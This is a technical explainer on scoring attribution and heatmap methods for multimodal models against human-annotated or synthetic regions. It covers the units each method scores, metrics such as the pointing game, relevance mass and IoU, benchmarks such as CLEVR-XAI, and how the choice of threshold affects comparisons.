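# Scoring attribution methods against annotated regions in multimodal models: pixels, patches and tokens

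## What attribution methods produce in a multimodal model

Multimodal models take in more than one kind of data, most often an image and a written question, and produce text. Attribution methods estimate which parts of that input contributed to a given output. If a model reports an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, an attribution method assigns a number to each part of the X-ray, and a researcher can view the numbers as a heatmap over the image. This attribution map might suggest that the answer came from the outline of the heart or from a printed label in the corner of the film.

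No one can look up the correct attribution map for a large neural network, so researchers often use an image in which people have marked the relevant part with a box or an outline. They then check to what extent the map's highest scores fall inside the marked region. This comparison is complicated because the scores may belong to single pixels, small squares, irregular segments or whole objects, while the annotated region has its own units.

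### How an image becomes tokens

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model whose basic version resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total. A vision encoder splits the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the size that *SigLIP 2* (2025) gives for encoders of this type. This produces a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each containing 196 pixels. The encoder computes one vector per patch, and a linear layer converts each vector to the length of the language model's word vectors. The 256 converted vectors are the visual tokens.

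Text tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words, follow the visual tokens in the same sequence. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. Versions of PaliGemma that take larger images use a finer grid, with 1,024 visual tokens for a 448-pixel image and 4,096 for an 896-pixel one. Other models reduce the number of visual tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 averages a 64 by 64 grid of patches down to 16 by 16, so each visual token covers sixteen patches.

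Each visual token corresponds to a fixed patch of the image. *Where To Look?* (2026) relies on this when it maps every token back to its patch and compares that patch with a marked box. But a token's content doesn't come only from its own patch. Inside the encoder, a mechanism called attention lets every patch draw information from the others, and Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that deeper layers often lose strict spatial structure as a result. In PaliGemma, the mixing continues in the language model, where visual tokens can also draw on the question. A high score for the token in row 5, column 9 is therefore a score for a vector computed at that position. Assigning that score to the patch's 196 pixels is a further step that is partly a matter of convention.

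A map also depends on which output is chosen. At each step, the language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and an attribution method can start from the logit of the token the model wrote. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate map for each word of the answer and then combines them, giving more weight to words that depend on the image. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", the words "floral" and "dress" get more weight than "the" and "is". Other researchers compute a single map for the likelihood of the complete answer. The same method can produce quite different maps for these two outputs, so methods have to be compared on the same output.

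### The families of methods and the units they score

**Attention.** In every layer, the model computes attention weights, which set how much each position draws from the positions available to it. A layer contains several attention heads that do this in parallel. The simplest baseline in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) averages the weights from an answer position *t* to a visual token *i* over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

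$$s_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,\,h} a_{\ell h}(t,i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token *i*, and $a_{\ell h}(t,i)$ is the attention weight in head *h* of layer $\ell$. The native unit is the visual token, so an image in PaliGemma gets 256 scores. Attention Rollout, a variant, multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information through the network. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) objects that raw attention maps explain only a subset of the model's computation and lack a strong causal link to the output. A position can receive a large weight even if the information it contributes doesn't change the answer.

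A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly. The plain gradient method in *Playing the network backward* (2026) scores each pixel by its largest absolute gradient over the colour channels. Integrated Gradients also scores pixels, but adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Other methods take gradients with respect to values inside the model. Bousselham and colleagues differentiate the logit with respect to the attention weights and keep the entries that connect the latest token to the visual tokens. They favour heads that respond more to the image than to text, and reshape the result into the token grid.

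Grad-CAM is probably the best-known gradient method, but in a transformer the name does not specify a single map. Its inventors designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers keep an explicit spatial layout. Transformers have no single equivalent, so researchers must choose a layer, a type of internal vector and a way of weighting the gradients, then reshape the token scores into a grid and enlarge it to the size of the image. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for one image and one standard vision transformer. Some of their examples highlight the dog in the image, and others look almost like the inverse. Of the 175 papers they audited, only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers.

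**Relevance propagation** methods start with the output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, under rules designed to keep the total constant. Shen notes that simple adaptations to transformers break this conservation because of the softmax, the nonlinear step that turns raw attention scores into weights. A later method, AttnLRP, adds rules for attention to fix this. These methods score visual tokens if the researcher stops the backward pass there, or pixels if the pass continues to the image.

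Some related methods trace contributions from token to token through the text the model has written. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example with a police officer's cap in an image of 176 patches. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th. Following the single strongest path through the model's written reasoning moves it to 51st, and adding up all paths moves it to 2nd. They picked the example to favour their own method, which adds up all paths, but the model and the image are the same for all three rankings.

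**Perturbation methods** hide part of the image, run the model again and measure the change, so the unit is whatever the researcher chooses to hide. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels on images resized to 224 by 224, which gives 784 blocks. Its Occlusion baseline blacks out the image piece by piece, and its RISE baseline blacks out a random half of the blocks in each of 64 copies. About two thirds of these blocks would straddle a patch boundary if laid over PaliGemma's grid of 14-pixel patches.

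Attribution methods can also score whole objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses a separate segmentation model to outline the objects, hides them alone and in combinations, and measures how much the meaning of the vision-language model's answer changes. Each object's score estimates its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of its average contribution across combinations of the other objects.

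*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, an algorithm that ranks image segments by search. It first divides the image into superpixels, irregular segments of similar-looking pixels, then selects them one at a time. At each step it picks the segment that most increases the sum of two quantities: the probability of the answer when the model is given only the selected segments, and the shortfall in that probability when the model is given only the rest. With 64 segments, the finest division tested, the average segment of a 224 by 224 image would cover 784 pixels, the area of four PaliGemma tokens. Ranking all 64 takes 2,080 evaluations. On one seven-billion-parameter model, EAGLE took about 436 seconds per caption, compared with 22 seconds for a gradient-based method, but needed far less memory.

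A researcher can also prompt the model for the coordinates of a box around its evidence. The unit of attribution is then the box, with no scores inside it. Coordinate formats vary between models. PaliGemma divides each axis into 1,024 steps, while the models in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) use either pixel coordinates or a scale from 0 to 1,000. That study asked three models for the region needed to answer a question. In one condition their boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19–62% of questions, and one model declined to give a box for 38% of the questions in one test set. Even when a model gives a box, the box is a new answer, and nothing ensures that it reflects the computation that produced the original answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models are trained inclines them to explain themselves in ways that sound convincing.

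The table sets the native units side by side for a 224 by 224 image and PaliGemma's 16 by 16 grid.

| Family | Native unit | Number of units | Needed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Visual token | 256 | Attention weights |
| Gradients | Pixel, or visual token | 50,176 or 256 | Gradients |
| Relevance propagation | Visual token, or pixel | 256 or 50,176 | Activations and a backward pass |
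| Perturbation | Block of pixels, or object | 784 blocks of 8 by 8, or a handful of objects | Text output or token probabilities |
| Search over segments | Superpixel | 36–64 in published tests | Token probabilities |
| Asking for a box | Box | Usually one or a few | Text output |

Attribution methods select units of different sizes, which complicates region tests. Selecting one more unit adds a single pixel for one method, 196 pixels for another and an entire car for a third. The annotated region is usually a box or an outline in pixels. To compare two methods, an evaluator must convert their maps to a common unit and decide how much each method may select, and both decisions affect the comparison.

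### What a region test measures

Suppose an annotator's box covers 40 of the 256 tokens in the grid, and a method selects the 64 tokens with the highest scores, 32 of which lie in the box. Recall is the share of the box's tokens that the method selected, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of the selected tokens that lie in the box, here 32 of 64, or 50%. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both the box and the selection by the number in at least one of them, which gives 32/72, or about 44%. A method that selected the entire image would have 100% recall, but its precision and IoU would both be about 16%.

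All three numbers measure whether the parts that a method scores highest coincide with the parts that people consider relevant. A researcher who uses them to judge the method has to assume that the model used the marked region. If the model relied on something else, an accurate map will miss that region, and the method will get a lower score.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other, and the paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will believe it. A region score measures plausibility, because it measures agreement with human judgement. It reflects faithfulness only to the extent that the model actually relies on the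 annotated region. Chen and colleagues test faithfulness by removing and restoring parts of the image, and separately test localization by checking whether the highest-scoring point falls on the annotated object.

The assumption that a correct answer depends on the annotated region often fails. Xiong and colleagues asked six models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings, then edited the images to test whether each correct answer depended on the region that experts had marked. On one dataset, Gemma 3 4B answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of all questions passed this causal check. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, did best when answering directly, with only 20% passing. Some failures may come from the check itself, which also rejects a question if the editing software doesn't remove the finding convincingly. The questions may also contribute. They all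 concern findings that are present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" can do well without using the region.

Region scores also vary with the model. Goldshmidt ran PixelSHAP on several models with the same questions. The top-ranked object was the intended one 67% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50% of the time for the smaller open model LLaVA-1.5. Goldshmidt interprets this as a sign that more advanced models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. That is plausible, but it means the score reflects both the method and the model.

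PixelSHAP could run on Gemini because it needs only inputs and outputs. Most methods need more, such as gradients or attention weights, which companies generally don't release for commercial models. Xiong and colleagues chose open-weight models for this reason. Yuan and colleagues also used open-weight models, as did Chen and colleagues, whose "black-box" search still requires the probability of each answer token. Researchers can study closed models only by changing the input or asking the model for a bounding box. Published rankings of attribution methods are therefore based mostly on open-weight models, many with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the methods would rank the same way on the largest commercial models.

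## Annotated regions and the scores computed from them

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the annotated region as a mask of "the true features that contribute to the model's output". Annotators cannot see those features, so they mark something easier to observe, such as the outline of a dog. How safely a researcher can assume that the model used the marked region depends on where that region comes from.

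### Regions marked by people

Many tests reuse the boxes and pixel masks of object-detection datasets. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) uses the boxes from PASCAL VOC and the masks from COCO. A mask follows the outline of the object, while a box also includes background in its corners. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses boxes but notes that masks would be more accurate. It also leaves out images in which the object fills more than half the frame, since almost any map would overlap such an object. Chen and colleagues score their maps against both boxes and masks.

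A box or mask shows where an object is, but the model may have used the surroundings. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep on an empty green hillside. Such a classifier may rely on the grass even when sheep are present, and a map that accurately showed this would score badly. Conversely, *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method that always favours the foreground will score well whatever the model does.

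Other datasets link regions to words. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) connects the phrases in 158,000 image captions to 276,000 hand-drawn boxes. This suits multimodal models, because a researcher can compare the map for the word "dog" with the box for that dog. *Where To Look?* similarly uses referring expressions, which are phrases that pick out one object, and correlates each visual token's causal contribution with the IoU between the token's patch and the object's box. Within one image, every patch that lies entirely inside the box has the same IoU, so the correlation mostly measures whether tokens inside the box contribute more than tokens outside it.

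A phrase annotation marks what the words refer to, but the model may have produced the words from other evidence. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* describes a classifier whose map for a sink highlighted the faucet instead. It treats this as a failure and explains that faucets and sinks often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map accurately showed what it relied on.

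Human attention maps record which parts of an image people use to answer a question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer. The workers rubbed with the mouse to sharpen as little of the photograph as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. A second group answered 78.7% of questions correctly from the partly sharpened images, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. The sharpened areas were therefore nearly sufficient for a person, but any larger area that contains them would be too. Das and colleagues point out that the smallest necessary area is hard to define in pixels, because people can often still answer after random pixels disappear.

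The workers also disagreed with one another. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each validation question, and the average rank correlation between them was 0.62, where 1 would mean that two people ranked all parts of the image identically. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) concludes from this figure that it is hard to say which map is correct.

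Some of the agreement comes from the layout of photographs. An artificial map that highlights only the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, while the best question-answering model that Das and colleagues tested reached 0.26. When they removed the human maps that correlated positively with the centre map, that model's correlation fell to 0.11. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that a centre map predicts human gaze well, although its four trained models stayed aligned with gaze beyond what the centre map explained.

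Shen used the maps from Das and colleagues to evaluate GLIMPSE on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, averaging at least three people's maps per question. This is a reasonable way to measure plausibility, but it is a weaker test of faithfulness than using object masks, because it assumes that the model relies on the regions people look at. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption. They argue that deep networks often reach decisions by different mechanisms from people, and that human attention is therefore not very relevant to analysing them.

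### Targets inserted into a grid

Researchers can avoid human judgement by placing the target themselves. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) arranges images of different classes in a mosaic and measures the share of positive attribution for a class that falls in that class's cell. A uniform map would score 25% in a 2 by 2 mosaic. This score can mislead because the classifier processes the whole mosaic. In one example with dogs in opposite corners, the features of one dog influenced the output for the other, so attribution outside the "correct" cell may have been accurate.

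*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) colours one cell of a 24 by 24 grid red and asks the model for the cell's coordinates. The model has to find the red cell to answer reliably, so we can be more confident that it uses the annotated region than we could with a box around a dog. The region may still be incomplete, because the model could also use the grid lines to count rows and columns.

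*Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) uses inserted targets to test heatmaps for document search. ColPali and ColQwen retrieve document pages by comparing each query token with each page patch, and ColPali's developers display these similarities as a heatmap over the page. Zimmermann and Boussard tested such heatmaps for both models and for Gemma 3 4B, which has no special training for retrieval. They sized the test images so that every cell coincided with the model's patches, which removes partial overlaps. Some words had to span several patches to be legible.

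They built four datasets of increasing realism:

- white pages with one black patch
- pages with a single word in the target patch
- pages with one word in the target patch and a different word in all the others
- pages with the target word among filler text

They moved the target through every position in the grid and repeated each configuration 20 times. Their accuracy measure counts a success if the highest-scoring patch belongs to the target. They also report a normalised rank, the share of patches that score higher than the best target patch:

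$$\text{Rank} = \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,j : s_j > \max_{i \in G} s_i\,\}\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of patches, $s_j$ is the score of patch *j*, and *G* is the set of target patches. The best result is zero, but a uniform map also gets zero because no patch scores higher than any other.

Wherever Zimmermann and Boussard placed the black patch on the white pages, ColPali never scored it highest, though it usually ranked near the top. The main exception was an O-shaped group of positions near the bottom left, which they traced to faulty output from the vision encoder. ColQwen's results also varied with position, with a gradient towards the bottom left. A test on ordinary photographs could easily miss these biases, because the content of a photograph also changes with position.

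Accuracy rose as the pages came to resemble real documents, but Gemma did best on pages with a single word. The two retrieval models, ColPali and ColQwen, did better on pages full of text. When the surrounding word was related in meaning to the target word, the retrieval models got slightly worse and Gemma improved.

This test establishes where the target is, but not what role it plays in an output. The maps measure how similar a word is to each patch, and Zimmermann and Boussard themselves argue that this similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. ColPali's misses on white pages could therefore be due to a poor map or to the pages being unlike anything in the model's training.

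### The scores and their formulas

Suppose an image has *N* units. Let $s_i$ be the attribution score of unit *i*, with negative scores set to zero, and let *G* be the set of units in the annotated region. Some evaluation scores also require a selection *S*, the set of units that the method treats as relevant. Vertical bars denote the number of units in a set.

The pointing game checks only the unit with the highest score:

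$$\text{PG} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\max_i s_i \in G\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average over many images is a hit rate. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced this test, the pointing game, and widened each target by 15 pixels so that coarse maps wouldn't fail for narrow misses. *CAMERAS* (2021) criticizes the pointing game for ignoring a map's precision, since only the maximum counts. A high score is also easy to get when objects are large and central. On PASCAL VOC, always pointing at the middle of the image hit the target 69.5% of the time, slightly more than one relevance propagation method achieved on one of the networks (68.1%). On COCO, where objects are smaller and scenes more crowded, pointing at the middle hit the target only 27.7% of the time.

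Ties cause a further problem, because the maximum of a map made of patches or superpixels can cover hundreds or thousands of pixels. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of these pixels lies in the annotated region, so a uniform map would always score a hit. *Playing the network backward* instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, and most of the advantage of two superpixel methods disappeared.

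Relevance mass uses the whole map:

$$\text{RM} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i}$$

*Score-CAM* calls relevance mass the energy-based pointing game. A uniform map scores $|G|/N$, the region's share of the image. Relevance mass needs no threshold, but it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. One very high score can therefore give an otherwise wrong map a high relevance mass if it falls inside the region, or give an otherwise good map a low one if it falls outside.

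The next four scores all compare the selection with the region. Three of them are the precision, recall and IoU defined earlier, and the fourth is F1:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|S \cap G|}{|S| + |G|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

The weakness of precision is that a method can reach 100% by selecting a single safe unit. Recall has the reverse weakness. If a method selects the whole image, then $S \cap G = G$, which gives

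$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|G|}{|G|} = 1 \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|G|}{N}$$

A method that selects the whole image achieves perfect recall without using any information about the model, and its precision equals the region's share of the image. Adding units to a selection can never lower recall, so a method allowed to select more units has an advantage on that score.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. On a single image, F1 and IoU always rank two maps the same way, since IoU equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, but their averages over many images can rank methods differently. Xiong and colleagues report all four scores for their chest X-ray benchmark.

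Arras and colleagues criticise IoU because a map must cover the whole object to score well, while a model may need only part of it. A map that highlights just a dog's face could be faithful and still have a low IoU. IoU also depends on how the researcher selects pixels from the map. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses an automatic threshold for each generated word's map. When a word or phrase has several tokens, it keeps the highest IoU among them, which favours the method. It also scores function words such as "the" separately.

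Rank accuracy fixes the budget at the size of the region. The method selects the $|G|$ units with the highest scores, and the result is the share of them that lie in the region. Since $|S| = |G|$,

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|} = \text{Recall}$$

Rank accuracy selects as many top-ranked units as the annotated region contains, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. Every method selects the same number of units, so none can raise its score by selecting more. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) presents rank accuracy as a special case of a "top-K" score, in which the researcher chooses how many units to select. The drawback of rank accuracy is that it takes this number from the annotation. In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand how many units are relevant, so rank accuracy doesn't measure whether a method could find the extent of the evidence on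 its own. When the region is a single patch, rank accuracy reduces to the pointing game.

Average precision avoids a fixed budget. It goes down the ranking, computes the precision each time it reaches a unit of the region, and averages the results:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \text{Precision}(r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of unit *i*, and $\text{Precision}(k)$ is the precision of the top *k* units. The main weakness of average precision is that its baseline depends on the region's size. A random order scores roughly $|G|/N$, so averages over datasets with large and small objects aren't comparable. Ties also need a rule, because their order affects the score. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses a related score, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel from the region outscores a random pixel from outside it. Random maps score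 50% whatever the region's size. If the region is small, however, a map can score well even though most of its top pixels lie outside the region.

### The same map under every score

The scores can disagree even on a small example. Maps A and B below each have 16 units whose values sum to 100. The annotated region is the four units in the middle, shown in bold.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&4&24\\3&\mathbf{20}&\mathbf{16}&1\\8&\mathbf{12}&\mathbf{2}&1\\6&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&6&2&1\\9&\mathbf{47}&\mathbf{5}&7\\2&\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{0}&2\\1&8&4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

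In map A, the highest score lies outside the region, in the top right corner, but the next three lie inside. With a budget of six units, the method selects the units with scores 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 6. Three of these are in the region, so precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/4. The union of the selection and the region has seven units, so IoU is 3/7. The region's units rank 2, 3, 4 and 9, so average precision is the mean of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/9, which is 0.59.

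| Score | Map A | Map B | Whole image selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0% | 100% | – |
| Relevance mass | 50% | 55% | – |
| Average precision | 59% | 49% | – |
| Rank accuracy (budget of 4) | 75% | 25% | – |
| Precision (budget of 6) | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Recall (budget of 6) | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| F1 (budget of 6) | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| IoU (budget of 6) | 43% | 25% | 25% |

The budgets in brackets apply to maps A and B. The last column selects all 16 units.

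Map A's scores range from 0% to 75%. Map B scores higher on the pointing game and relevance mass, and map A scores higher on all the other metrics. Selecting the whole image gives higher recall than either map and the same F1 and IoU as map B.

Map B also shows how sensitive relevance mass is to the scale of the scores. Squaring every score leaves the order of the units unchanged, so no other row of the table would change, but map B's relevance mass would rise from 55% to 89%. This sensitivity matters in practice because pixel-level methods give separate scores for red, green and blue, which researchers have to combine. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and found that those that square the scores gave the best relevance mass.

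Published results contain similar reversals. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tests two versions of its method. The contrastive version subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, which leaves mainly the most distinctive part of the object. On GoogLeNet, it scored 85.1% at the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, against 79.3% for the plain version. In the paper's ImageNet test, a box drawn from the map had to reach an IoU of at least 50% with the annotated box. The contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images, and the plain version on 38.7%.

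### CLEVR-XAI: scenes with known relevant objects

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses computer-generated scenes to make the annotated region more trustworthy. Each of its 10,000 images contains 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface. A short program generates each question and computes the answer. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program has to find the sphere, which identifies the relevant object, and the renderer supplies that object's exact pixels. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparison or spatial relations.

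The grey surface carries no information about the answer, apart from shadows, which the masks leave out. The objects often stand close together or overlap, so the model can't easily recognise a shape from the empty space around it. Several questions share an image, so a method has to highlight different objects for different questions.

Arras and colleagues trained a small 12-layer question-answering network, which answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They scored ten attribution methods by relevance mass and rank accuracy, using only questions the network answered correctly. The table gives average results for five of the methods on simple questions, first with the target object as the region and then with all objects in the scene.

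| Method | Mass, target | Mass, all objects | Rank accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 85% | 96% | 72% | 74% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 97% | 53% | 72% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 73% | 49% | 34% |
| Guided Backprop | 58% | 72% | 53% | 48% |
| Grad-CAM | 9% | 32% | 17% | 39% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network. LRP did best on the target object under both scores.

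The good results for Guided Backprop contradict earlier work that scrambled the weights of trained networks and checked whether the maps changed. Guided Backprop failed that test and Grad-CAM passed. *Score-CAM* leaves Guided Backprop out of its comparison on the grounds that it works like an edge detector. On CLEVR-XAI's plain background, an edge detector would do well when the region includes all objects, but it could not pick out the object the question concerns. The average target makes up about a sixth of the total object area, yet Guided Backprop placed about four fifths of the mass it assigned to objects on the target. That is good evidence that its maps depended on the question, at least in this network. It is unclear whether this holds for a large multimodal transformer.

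Grad-CAM scored poorly partly because its maps are coarse. The network's last convolutional layer produces a grid of only 7 by 7 cells for a 128 by 128 image, so each cell covers roughly 330 pixels once Grad-CAM enlarges its map. The average small target has 189 pixels. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 17% to 55%, level with the plain gradient.

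The methods' settings also affected the scores. Integrated Gradients got a relevance mass of 71% when its path started from an image in the dataset's average colour, and 27% when it started from a black image, as its inventors had suggested. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 10 points with its inventors' recommended settings. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same questions for which they report results, so the table shows what each method can do after a kind of tuning that isn't possible without masks.

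They also checked their main assumption, that the network relies on the target object to answer simple questions, by restricting the test to colour questions. The target mask should be especially reliable for these, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The results for the three best methods barely changed, which suggests that the network relied on the target for other simple questions too.

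The assumption can fail when the network answers wrongly. For one image, the network called a yellow rubber ball brown. The maps highlighted a brown cylinder nearby, and every method put zero relevance mass on the ball. Arras and colleagues conclude that such cases don't belong in the evaluation. In another image, the network called a small purple block blue, and they infer that it had based its answer on a large blue cube. LRP put 37% of its mass on the purple block, and the plain gradient put 94% there. If the inference is right, the gradient got the higher score for the worse map. But the inference rests on heatmaps, and the masks can't establish which heatmap is right. Xiong and colleagues filter more strictly, using a causal check.

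### One object or every object in the question

Complex questions often have no single correct mask. One CLEVR-XAI question is about objects the same size as a small, shiny brown sphere. Arras and colleagues build three masks for it from the program's intermediate steps. The narrowest contains only the sphere, which the program must identify uniquely. The second adds the three other small objects. The third also adds a large purple cylinder, because the program's search for the sphere covered all shiny objects. A fourth mask contains every object in the scene.

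The choice of mask affects the comparison between methods. On complex questions, LRP led Integrated Gradients in relevance mass by 82% to 67% with the narrowest mask and by 91% to 87% with the widest of the three. With a mask covering all objects in the scene, Integrated Gradients led by 97% to 96%, because it placed almost no relevance on the background but was less selective among objects. As Arras and colleagues emphasise, the overall order of the methods stayed largely the same.

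A larger mask can only raise relevance mass, because the total stays fixed while more of it falls inside. Recall and rank accuracy can fall, because the method must identify a larger region. In the table for simple questions, enlarging the region from the target to all objects raised SmoothGrad's relevance mass from 60% to 73% but lowered its rank accuracy from 49% to 34%. Grad-CAM had the lowest rank accuracy of all the tested methods for the target, but overtook SmoothGrad when the region covered all objects.

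The small maps show the same effect. Suppose the question mentions a second object, which occupies the two units in the top right corner. Map A's highest score now counts as a hit. Its relevance mass rises from 50% to 78%, and its rank accuracy falls from 75% to 67%. Map B's relevance mass rises only from 55% to 58%, so map A now leads on this score as well.

Whether the mask should cover one object or every object mentioned depends on the question. If someone asks whether a cup is to the left of a plate, the answer depends on both objects, and a mask of the cup alone would count accurate attribution to the plate as an error. If someone asks for the colour of the cup next to the plate, the plate only helps to find the cup, and a model could ignore the plate if the scene has only one cup. Plural phrases raise the same problem. *Phrase Localization and Visual Relationship Detection with Comprehensive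 Image-Language Cues* (2016) represents "four men" by the union of their four boxes. If the boxes are equally large and don't overlap, a map that covers exactly one box has 100% precision and 25% recall, although one man may have been enough for the model to write the word "men".

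## Choosing the threshold that turns a map into a region

Most attribution methods score every unit but don't select any. To compute precision, recall, F1 or IoU, an evaluator has to choose a threshold, the score above which a unit counts as selected. The threshold controls the size of the selection, and with it the recall, but it can't correct the order of the scores. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) give the example of a duck classifier for which water is stronger evidence than the ducks' feet. Any threshold low enough to select the feet also selects the water.

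### Ways to cut a map

The simplest rule is to rescale each map's scores to run from 0 to 1 and select every unit above a fixed value, such as 0.2. The number of selected units then depends on how the scores are distributed. A percentile threshold instead selects a fixed share of the units, such as the top 10%, and a fixed budget selects a set number. Another rule selects units from the highest score down until they hold a chosen share of the map's total score, or mass. Otsu's method, an automatic rule from image processing, splits the scores into a high and a low group so that scores within each group vary as little as possible.

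None of these rules uses the annotated region, provided that the evaluator picks the number in advance. Two other approaches do use annotations. The evaluator can try many thresholds on each test image and keep the one whose region best matches the annotated one, or tune a single threshold on held-out annotated images and apply it to every test image.

The table shows the rules applied to maps A and B from the previous section. It omits tuning on held-out data because that would need more images.

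| Rule | Uses the test image's annotation | Map A: units | Map A: recall | Map A: IoU | Map B: units | Map B: recall | Map B: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value (20% of the maximum) | No | 6 | 75% | 43% | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Percentile (top 25%) | No | 4 | 75% | 60% | 4 | 25% | 14% |
| Fixed budget (6 units) | No | 6 | 75% | 43% | 6 | 50% | 25% |
| Share of mass (80%) | No | 5 | 75% | 50% | 6 | 50% | 25% |
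| Otsu's method | No | 4 | 75% | 60% | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Best IoU for each map | Yes | 4 | 75% | 60% | 8 | 75% | 33% |

Map A's recall is the same under every rule, while map B's ranges from 25% to 75%. Map B has one very high score, so a fixed threshold selects only that unit. The threshold with the best IoU selects half of map B, which makes its recall equal to map A's.

Fixed thresholds cause similar problems on real images. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws a box around the largest connected group of selected pixels in a radar image. In one example, a threshold of 45% of the maximum gave a good fit, while 30% included too much background and a higher value covered only part of the object. Other images needed different thresholds for the best fit. ChestX-ray14, a chest X-ray benchmark, applies thresholds of 0.235 and 0.706 to every map.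 *CLARiTy* (2025) objects that these values ignore the model and the data, although accuracy is sensitive to them.

A fixed threshold can also make later methods look like more of an improvement than they are. Choe and colleagues studied methods that locate objects after training only on image labels. The oldest, class activation mapping (CAM), is the forerunner of Grad-CAM and tends to highlight a small, distinctive part of the object, such as a duck's face. Later methods highlight more of the object. At a fixed threshold, usually 0.2, a wider map produces a larger box, which can fit the object better. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold, the later methods' advantage over CAM largely disappeared. Earlier papers had reported a rise from 49.4% to 62.3% on photographs of birds. In the new comparison, which also gave every method the same annotated images for tuning,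 CAM averaged 63.8% over three datasets and the best later method averaged 64.0%.

For datasets with boxes, Choe and colleagues score each method at the single threshold that works best over all the test images. This uses the test annotations, but choosing one threshold for thousands of images allows much less overfitting than choosing one for each image. *CLARiTy* instead tunes on held-out X-rays, trying 15,390 combinations of five settings for each medical finding. Held-out annotations can contribute a lot of information. When Choe and colleagues trained a simple model directly on their tuning images, it averaged 75.7%, well above all the methods that used those images only to choose settings.

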